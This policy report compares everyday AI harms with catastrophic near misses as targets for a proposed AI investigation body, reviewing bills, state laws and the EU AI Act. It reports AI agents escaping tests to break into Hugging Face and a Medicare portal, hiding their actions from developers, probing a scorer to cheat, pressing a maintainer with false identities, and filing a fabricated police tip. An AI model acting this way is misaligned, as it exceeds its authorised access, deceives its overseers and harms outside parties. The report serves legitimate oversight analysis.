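# What an AI investigation body should investigate: everyday consumer harms or catastrophic near misses

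## What an investigation body does, and the two kinds of event in dispute

An AI investigation body would do for AI failures roughly what accident boards do for plane crashes. It would be an independent public body that finds out why an event happened and recommends changes, without assigning legal blame or enforcing rules. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the United States create one, and members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills for similar boards. There is less agreement on what the body should investigate. Some people think first of harms from ordinary products, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's self-harm or a scoring system that marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Others think of rarer events, often inside AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), that did little damage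 but might have done a great deal.

### The accident-board model

Proposals for an AI investigation body usually take the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as their model. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, along with significant events on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967.

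Congress set up the NTSB within the Department of Transportation in 1967, then moved it out in 1974 on the ground that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of the others. The department writes safety rules and runs air traffic control through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so an accident may expose the department's own faults. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk, a finding its investigators would have had to make about their own employer if the board had still been part of the department.

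Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, whose case for an AI equivalent appears in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, note that the NTSB can issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony). Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the board may question employees and hire outside experts. Much of its evidence is recorded by machines. In 2025, its staff read out data from 529 vehicle recorders and other electronic devices. Reading such data is probably the part of the job that carries over most directly to AI, since the traces of an AI failure are mostly logs.

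The board determines a probable cause from the evidence. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB traced the blowout to four bolts that were already missing when the airline received the airplane. Other institutions were responsible for deciding whether anyone owed the passengers money.

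The board then addresses public recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat, but it cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to follow them. It has issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed about 13,000, and it counts 82% of the closed ones as implemented. That figure is somewhat flattering, because the NTSB does the grading itself and leaves out recommendations that are still open. But recommendations can work quickly. After the collision near Reagan airport, the board issued urgent ones in March 2025, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once, about ten months before the investigation ended.

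Besides investigating accidents, the NTSB acts as a judge when pilots and mechanics appeal FAA penalties. It received 284 new appeals in 2025. Its investigations do not depend on this role, so an AI investigation body modeled on the NTSB could leave it out.

A regulator, a court and the police may all examine the same event as an investigation body, but for different purposes. A regulator wants to know whether a company broke a rule. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, has enforced the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can formally request information from companies to check their compliance, fine them for misleading answers, and run its own evaluation of a model if the answers fall short. A court decides who is liable, using the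 evidence the parties choose to bring, and if they settle, the public may learn very little. Police and prosecutors look for a crime. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the duties of the US Justice Department's new AI task force, which cover organising enforcement, avoiding overlap between cases and advising on legislation, but not finding out why a system failed. Some AI failures may have no culprit, and a criminal inquiry would then close with the cause still unknown.

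One reason to keep these jobs apart is that punishing people makes them less willing to talk. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and distinguished two aims, learning from an event and holding someone accountable for it. They found that few systems pursue both, because the two aims require conflicting designs. Companies will not report much directly to their regulator under a voluntary scheme if a fine may follow. The drawback of separation is that an investigation body offers the person harmed an explanation but no remedy.

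### Everyday harms and warning events

An *everyday harm* is harm that deployed AI products do to ordinary people in normal use. It is often small or hidden in each case but large in total. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its AI tool, Grok. Doctored sexual pictures, some of which may have shown children, had been circulating on X (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Users had to ask for such pictures, so the case borders on misuse, but it still counts as an everyday harm because it arose from a consumer tool in public use and harmed private people.

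A *warning event* is a rare event with limited harm that shows how a catastrophe could happen. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave a cybersecurity challenge to advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software. In 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents left the exercise and acted against real projects and people. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often products on sale would behave this way.

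Warning events cover near misses, safety failures inside developers, and dangerous misuse, such as a person getting help from a model towards a biological weapon. The category is wider than the one the US government now uses. On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies published guidance that defines a *control incident* as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the oversight their operator has set. (The official term is "SI control incident", because the Trump administration has renamed AI "super intelligence".) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction. A terrorist's successful use of a model would therefore be a warning event but not a control incident.

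In ordinary speech, a "near miss" is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim make this a strict division: an incident that did harm is a harm event, and one that could have but did not is a near miss. Either can be preceded by a *hazard*, a dangerous condition in the system itself. The Alaska Airlines flight fits this scheme only in part. The missing bolts were the hazard, and the blowout was a harm event, since eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft was substantially damaged. But the blowout was also a near miss for the loss of the whole airplane, and the NTSB's chairwoman wrote that the accident had endangered all 177 people on board.

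An AI event can likewise be both an actual harm and a near miss for something worse. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that Arnold and Llerena call serious and costly. The breach actually harmed Hugging Face, and under the federal guidance it was also a completed control incident, because a "control near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. It was a near miss only in relation to a larger disaster, such as the same behaviour directed at a hospital network. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, reasoned this way about another OpenAI agent, which had entered an old Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes him as saying that the direct implications were minor but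 that "in other areas there might be more serious implications".

An investigator who calls an event a near miss should be able to name the disaster that could have happened and say what prevented it. In the British test, one volunteer's judgement prevented it, and knowing that is more useful than knowing only that no harm followed. Otherwise, almost any software fault could be called a near miss for a global catastrophe, and an investigation body could justify any caseload.

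### How the two kinds compare

| Feature | Everyday harm | Warning event |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Continuous, mostly uncounted | Rare per run of a system, but dozens disclosed in 2026 |
| Harm per event | Trivial to fatal; large in total | Little or none so far; possibly enormous |
| Who notices | The person harmed, relatives, journalists; sometimes nobody | The developer or the outside party affected, often late |
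| Who holds the evidence | Split among the user, the business using the system and the developer | Mostly the developer |
| Does another body already act? | Often, though unevenly | Seldom with both the power and the expertise |

Neither kind of event has been counted well. The best-known public databases of everyday harms are crowdsourced, so their counts partly reflect how much attention each kind of harm attracts. Wei and Heim note that these databases also often lack the information needed to learn from an event. The numbers for warning events come from the companies. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security firm, writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and that by his own tally the number is probably over 80. He has a commercial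 interest in the subject, but the lower figure rests on the companies' own disclosures. The events do look rare relative to the volume of testing. Anthropic, another large developer, searched more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and identified three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. More Anthropic cases emerged later, so that count was a minimum.

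The two kinds of event do not divide neatly by how much harm each event causes. An everyday harm can be a death, as in the cases that families have linked to chatbots. Some of the warning events disclosed so far seem trivial, such as when Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. An investigator would list such an event because of the capacity it reveals, and the two camps disagree about how much that capacity should count.

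People notice everyday harms one at a time. A rejected job applicant sees one rejection, and only someone who can compare thousands can detect a bias. Even the company that ran the system may miss a warning event. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, and the tip went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

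The evidence splits in a similar way. In a case of everyday harm, the user may have the conversation, an employer or bank may have records of the decision, and the developer may have the design records. Wei and Heim compare this with pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and several government departments each have part of the information. After a warning event, the developer has nearly everything that explains why the agent acted. The outside party has only the traces the agent left, though these can be substantial. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from such traces. Arnold and Llerena write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined OpenAI's side of that breach had OpenAI's consent.

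Existing institutions can act on everyday harms more easily, as the Commission's case against X shows. Consumer, data protection and discrimination law each cover some of these harms. The coverage has gaps, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement may also leave a harm unexplained. The case against X could end in a penalty without any public account of how the tool came to produce the images.

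### Where things stand in December 2026

No government appears to have a standing investigation body with compulsory powers over AI incidents in general. Transport boards can examine AI in the vehicles they already cover, and the NTSB covers uncrewed aircraft. Elsewhere, the bodies with compulsory powers are regulators or prosecutors.

The EU comes nearest. Its AI Act obliges providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to report serious incidents, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In early November it sent both companies further questions because, Virkkunen said, the reports it had received did not give an overall view. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January; a spokesperson confirmed only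 the information requests. The Act provides the strongest compulsory power now in existence, but it may not cover the AI agent escapes that prompted its use. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore think it does not cover these escapes, while a Commission official argues that it can if an escape affects the EU market.

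In the United States, federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary, and so is the safety accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump set up on 4 October, has 120 days to make recommendations. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that on 10 October the force told companies to report rogue agents immediately or face consequences. That demand seems to rest more on political pressure than on statute, because a week later the force's head, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describe the two bills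 closest to the accident-board model, neither of which has become law.

Australia proposes a duty on developers to disclose incidents rapidly and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, but again no investigation body. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach but has not published the full report, whereas an accident board would normally have published its findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason for not publishing.

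People disagree about which events a new body should investigate first. Some favor everyday harms, because deployed products are hurting people now and the total harm is large. Others favor warning events, because these may be the only chance to learn about a catastrophe before one happens. Investigators and money are limited, so whoever writes the mandate must either rank the two kinds of case or give them to separate institutions.

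## What laws and proposals would have the body investigate

Two bills now before Congress would create an AI investigation body, and both would limit it to cyber incidents. Most other legislation on AI incidents requires developers to report certain events to an official but leaves open whether anyone then investigates the causes. Proposals from outside Congress are broader, and a few would have one body investigate both biased algorithms and runaway AI agents.

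### Two bills that would create an investigator

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. He complained that the public was learning the details "piecemeal", from companies with little incentive to disclose their own failures. AI developers do let in outside groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, but they control the scope, terms and timing of that work, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

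Markey's board would have five seats, as the NTSB does, and one party could fill at most three of them. The president would choose the members, subject to the Senate's approval, and each would serve for five years. The board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and it could subpoena witnesses but not assign legal fault. The board would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses in which such a hack was "narrowly averted". It would also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight.

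ExecutiveGov describes the scope slightly more broadly, as covering major cyber incidents on federal civilian systems and on outside systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. Under the narrower description, the board could have examined the July break-in at Hugging Face, a private company, only if a website that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure. The bill would also open a voluntary, anonymised channel for reporting near misses, so the board might never learn of one inside an AI developer unless someone chose to report it.

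Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks. Like Markey's board, this one would have no power to regulate or punish. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its members would need a majority vote to open a case. They would also have to publish their selection criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, and would investigate major cyber incidents in general, including attacks linked to AI. An AI case would therefore compete for staff with ransomware and foreign espionage cases.

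The board's place inside CISA is a weakness. CISA tells federal agencies which software flaws to patch first, so a serious hack of a federal network may be partly CISA's fault, and the board would have to say so about its parent agency. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict. Letting the board choose its cases by majority vote is easier to defend. Congress can oblige the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident because there is little doubt about what counts as one. Nobody could investigate every major cyber incident, let alone every AI failure, so the board has to choose, and published criteria would at least let outsiders notice when it passed over a case it should have taken.

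Neither board could investigate a chatbot-linked death or a biased hiring system, because these are not cyber incidents. Markey addresses harms from chatbots in other bills, which his office says include a Youth AI Privacy Act that would require AI companies to put privacy safeguards in their chatbots. He would therefore investigate rogue agents but regulate chatbots. This division makes sense when the cause of an everyday harm is already clear and Congress can write a rule without an investigation, as it perhaps can for the collection of children's data. It makes less sense for a suicide after months of conversation, where the cause is in dispute.

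### Proposals from outside Congress

Arnold and Llerena, whose article in The Guardian called for an AI equivalent of the NTSB, want a federal body to investigate "serious AI incidents". That phrase could cover a death linked to a chatbot, but the incidents they discuss are all break-ins by AI agents. To reassure developers, they say investigations should open "only upon clear triggers and be bound to the incident", as quoted by Common Dreams, and one agency should have priority so that a company does not face several inquiries at once. Binding an investigation to the incident suits a break-in, which has a start, an end and a victim, but it would hamper an inquiry into a hiring tool, because no single decision is the incident.

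*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, is also about warning events. Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. He would require an independent investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. His other recommendations concern the records developers keep, safe harbour for those who report early, ways to trace an agent to its operator, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise. He argues that the voluntary, limited investigations of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions open.

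The idea of an accident board for algorithms began with everyday harms. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "faulty, biased, or malicious" algorithms. He wanted independent experts to review important systems before use and monitor them continuously, as well as analyse disasters afterwards. If the board approved a system that later failed, it would have a stake in the findings of its own inquiry.

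CSET would cover both kinds of event. In 2024 it proposed that the federal government learn about AI incidents through mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from ordinary citizens, and that an independent agency investigate. The citizens' reports matter most for everyday harms, because the person harmed is often the only one who has noticed. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has proposed a federal hub that would gather incident reports as comprehensively as possible, but its main purpose would be to collect and analyse data. Wei and Heim don't argue for a particular caseload, but they treat the type of incident and how far the harm materialised as separate design choices. An accident board could therefore collect near misses from chatbots, such as conversations in which a user came close to self-harm and a relative stepped in, although public debate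 often assumes that a body interested in near misses must be a body for catastrophes.

Some people want no new body. At a hearing of the House Oversight Committee on 2 December, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before considering new ones. He pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours new technology, told the committee that the break-ins "trace back to human decisions". He said people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and the law could hold them to reasonable care.

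The hacking law fits these events poorly. Johnson (2026) points out in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that it requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no human asked the agent to break in. Chilson's point about human decisions is stronger, but it supports having an investigator more than he allows. Before anyone can judge whether a developer took reasonable care, somebody has to establish what its staff decided and what they knew at the time.

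Burlison also objected that a regulation may take two or three years to write, by which time the technology will have changed. This is a fair worry about detailed technical rules. It applies less to a board that investigates whatever has gone wrong, though the wording of the criteria that trigger an investigation could still become outdated.

### Bills that only require reports

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed on warning events among the bills that stop at reporting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24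 hours. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report from a developer. Members of the public could also submit reports, but the Under Secretary would not have to read those. From 2028, Congress would receive an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, so readers might learn that five models had escaped their developers' control but not how. The bill also requires the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to assess their safety plans at least every six months. Those assessors would judge whether the plans were adequate rather than explain particular failures.

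The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days to report an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and conduct investigations. An accident board has the same powers, but the bill provides them for enforcing the reporting duty. An official using them to show that a developer should have reported an escape might learn much about its cause, but would have no duty to explain the cause or publish a finding.

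Moran's list of reportable matters is unusual because it includes some that are not events. A developer would have to report that a model has capabilities that could materially speed up the making of a biological weapon, even if nobody had tried to use them. In Wei and Heim's terms, this is a hazard. An official would want to know about it, but an accident investigator would have nothing to investigate yet.

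The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to design evaluations of dangerous capabilities and write best practices, rather than to investigate incidents. Incident reports would go separately to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), submitted voluntarily by companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers. According to the House Science Committee's summary, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would also have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities and failures.

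In November three House members from both parties released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks and to disclose how they use AI to do their own research. The act would also create civil penalties and channels for working with government and outside researchers. As Johnson describes it, the outline doesn't include an investigator either.

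### The triggers in California, New York, the EU and federal guidance

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

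- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to draw out such deception.

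A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the reporting is meant to ensure that the state tracks "severe or high-risk events". However, only the deception clause covers a high risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

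The FRONTIER Act copies these four categories almost word for word, and the Institute for Law & AI describes the incident rules in the draft it grew out of as similar to California's and New York's. But the federal bill drops the words about death and bodily injury from the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. A developer that lost control of a model would therefore have to report it even if nobody was hurt, which California law does not require.

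New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this fixed deadline with the tiered ones in California and the EU. The legislature's original 2025 text was broader than California's law. It covered a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's SB 53, so the two laws should usually cover the same incidents.

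The EU's trigger depends mainly on harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list covers much more of ordinary life than the American lists. It omits near misses, and a loss of control counts only if it has one of these results.

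In their October guidance, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA took the opposite approach, defining a control incident by what the agent did without instruction, whether or not it caused injury or loss. Developers are not legally required to follow the guidance.

### Four events, nine texts

This section checks whether each law or proposal would cover four events. Two are real events, in which AI agents broke out of tests into other companies and Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The other two, a suicide and a hiring tool, represent familiar kinds of cases. Some of the answers are judgements about wording that no court has interpreted.

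| Text | Chatbot-linked suicide | Biased hiring tool | Agent breaks out of a test into another company | Agent files real government forms by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Probably not | No | No, according to state officials | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Yes, if the AI contributed to the death | Yes, but the duty on such tools starts in December 2027 | Disputed | Probably not |
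| Federal guidance (voluntary) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the action counts as significant |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably not | No | Probably yes | Unclear |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | No | No | Yes, unless the exclusion for tests applies | Probably not |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill, voluntary reports) | Probably yes | No | Probably yes | No |
| Markey's board (bill) | No | No | Yes, if it affects federal systems or critical infrastructure | Probably not |
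| ROOT CAUSE board (bill) | No | No | Yes, if the incident is major and members vote for it | Probably not |

The suicide falls outside most of the American texts because the chatbot was doing what its makers released it to do. A lawyer might argue that SB 53's loss-of-control clause covers a chatbot that encouraged self-harm against its developer's rules. The statute doesn't define loss of control, so the argument has some chance, but the law's other clauses are about stolen models and mass casualties. It is much easier to bring the death under Article 3(49) of the European law, which includes the words "directly or indirectly". Even there, the developer is the first to decide whether its product contributed to the death.

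Harm from the hiring tool gets the least coverage. The American texts list deaths, weapons, hacking, property damage and loss of control, but not lost jobs. CSIS also notes that SB 53 and RAISE impose duties only on model developers. The seller of the hiring software and the employer using it would therefore have no duty to report, however the laws defined an incident. The EU covers discrimination, but its duties on recruitment tools have not yet taken effect.

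Article 3(49) would also be hard for an investigation body to adopt, because the clause depends on a breach of legal obligations. A body that doesn't decide legal questions couldn't tell whether an incident qualified for investigation. A statistical test would suit it better, for example a large gap in selection rates between groups that the employer can't explain by the requirements of the job.

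GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, a conclusion that depends on how a few words in the statute are read. Nobody was hurt, so the loss-of-control clause did not apply, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Arnold and Llerena, drawing on METR's investigation, write that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior" from OpenAI's staff and wanted to learn how the automated scorer might detect their cheating. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, and it happened during a cybersecurity test, which was not designed to draw out deception. The clause also requires that the episode demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The officials' answer implies that it did not, but others could reasonably disagree, since hundreds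 of agents cooperated in the attack. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

Almost none of the laws and proposals would cover the mistaken forms. The event comes close to the remit of Markey's board because the State Department is a federal agency, but 20 incomplete visa applications are hardly a major cyber incident. The federal guidance might count them, because an agent filed real documents with a government without being instructed to. A body that had to fully investigate every such event would soon run out of staff. But a short written report would be worthwhile, since the same mistake with payments or prescriptions would be serious.

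### Triggers based on harm and triggers based on loss of control

A harm trigger is easy to apply when the harm is a death, because the developer can't redefine a death and the people affected can report it themselves. But harm often depends on luck. In the British test described earlier, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and a volunteer refused it. If the volunteer had been tired and accepted the code, a harm trigger might have applied, even though the agent's behaviour would have been the same. Many everyday harms also become visible only when many cases are added up. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count casualties only from a single incident, and none of the nine texts has a trigger that adds up small harms across cases.

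A loss-of-control trigger doesn't depend on luck in this way, but it gives the developer much more discretion. The developer has the logs, knows what it told the agent to do, and decides whether an odd action amounts to losing control. Because the FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control, a nervous company might report every agent that went beyond its instructions, while a less scrupulous one might report none.

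Tests make this worse because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in their models during them. A trigger without an exception for tests would bring in thousands of planned results. But many of the warning events of 2026 happened during tests, so a broad exception would exclude much of what the trigger is meant to cover. Chilson and METR have both said that the break-ins occurred partly because companies had lowered their safeguards for testing. Moran's bill has the most careful wording. It excludes behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. The last condition is right in principle, but the developer would decide whether its own model met it.

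The Moran bill also has the best near-miss clause. It requires a report if a listed incident was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The bill gives a third party's conduct as an example of such circumstances, which would cover the volunteer who refused the malicious code. Developers would not have to report events that their own safeguards stopped. Investigators would lose some useful information as a result, because they can also learn from a last safeguard that barely held. But the rule gives officials a factual question to ask and keeps the category of near miss from expanding to include everything.

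A body that investigates both consumer harms and near misses probably needs a separate trigger for each. For a chatbot, the trigger could be a death or serious injury with some evidence that the product contributed. For an agent, it could be that the agent acted, without instruction, on a system belonging to someone outside the test. That is narrower than asking whether the developer lost control, and the outside party can often check it from its own records. This trigger would have covered the Hugging Face breach from the day someone first identified the agents.

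Whatever the wording, the threshold for a report should be lower than the threshold for an investigation, because a report might take a developer a day to write and an investigation might occupy several people for months. The body could then keep the visa applications on file and look again if other companies' agents began to do the same thing. California's threshold for reports is about where a threshold for a major investigation might go, so its officials have no right to be told about many events they might want to compare.

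### After the November elections

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and for a combined package eligible for a floor vote in December. The package would also block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the package would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal. If that happened, the change to California's loss-of-control trigger would apply nationwide.

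Democrats won both chambers in November and will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. These results improve the prospects of Markey's bill, though 56 senators can't end a filibuster on their own, and President Trump would still have to sign it. The ROOT CAUSE Act has a Democratic co-sponsor and may be the easier compromise. House Democrats have also promised their own investigations into AI companies from January. Those could obtain documents sooner than a new board, but a committee chair would pick the cases, and the other party would have less reason to accept the findings.

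The division of work among congressional committees may also help explain why both investigator bills are about cyber incidents. The ROOT CAUSE Act came from Republicans on the Homeland Security Committee, whose jurisdiction includes CISA, while Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection. A bill for a board that investigated both hacks and chatbots would involve both committees. Obernolte and Trahan split their original 269-page draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. One solution would be a select committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

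## How the body learns of an event and secures the records

A trigger works only if someone tells the body about the event. Everyday harms often have a witness outside the company. A family finds the conversations on a dead relative's phone, a journalist tests a product, or a rejected applicant sues and gets the employer's records through the court. The body can hear of such cases without the developer's help, though it will hear more from people who know how to complain. A failure inside an AI developer may have no outside witness. Of the roughly 30 agent incidents that developers had disclosed by October, only about half reached an outside party, according to TechRadar. The public depended on the companies to disclose the rest.

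An outside party can also overlook an event in its own records. A spam filter caught the false murder tip, so Philadelphia police had it for 81 days without knowing that a model had written it.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

The police and Anthropic give matching dates for the Philadelphia case. The police statement, reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, puts the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, stopped the automated test that had produced it, and told the police on 7 October. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

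The first-hand evidence on the Medicare breach comes from OpenAI's testimony and the Australian government's papers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's agent got into non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, and the company learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Documents tabled in parliament date the discovery to 12 August, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

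| Event | Time before the developer noticed | Time from noticing to telling the party affected |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | About 55 days | About 29 days |
| Visa applications to the State Department | Up to 13 months | Under two weeks |

The visa figure is the least certain. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan outlet PJ Media, cites a State Department official who dated 19 of the 20 applications to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the months as May and August without a year.

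In all three cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew of the incident. A stricter reporting deadline could have saved at most nine days in Philadelphia and about a month in Australia, much less than an earlier search of the test records could have saved. Both companies began searching because of the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in that breach. OpenAI found the Australian breach in a similar review. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, the company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they recorded a break-in from January.

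The Australian government then added its own delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five days to alert the national cybersecurity centre, and the prime minister's office heard only the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Albanese told the public on 23 September, 97 days after the breach. He blamed OpenAI for writing to a public mailbox. An investigation body could prevent this cheaply by publishing one address for urgent notices and checking it daily.

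### Mandatory reports

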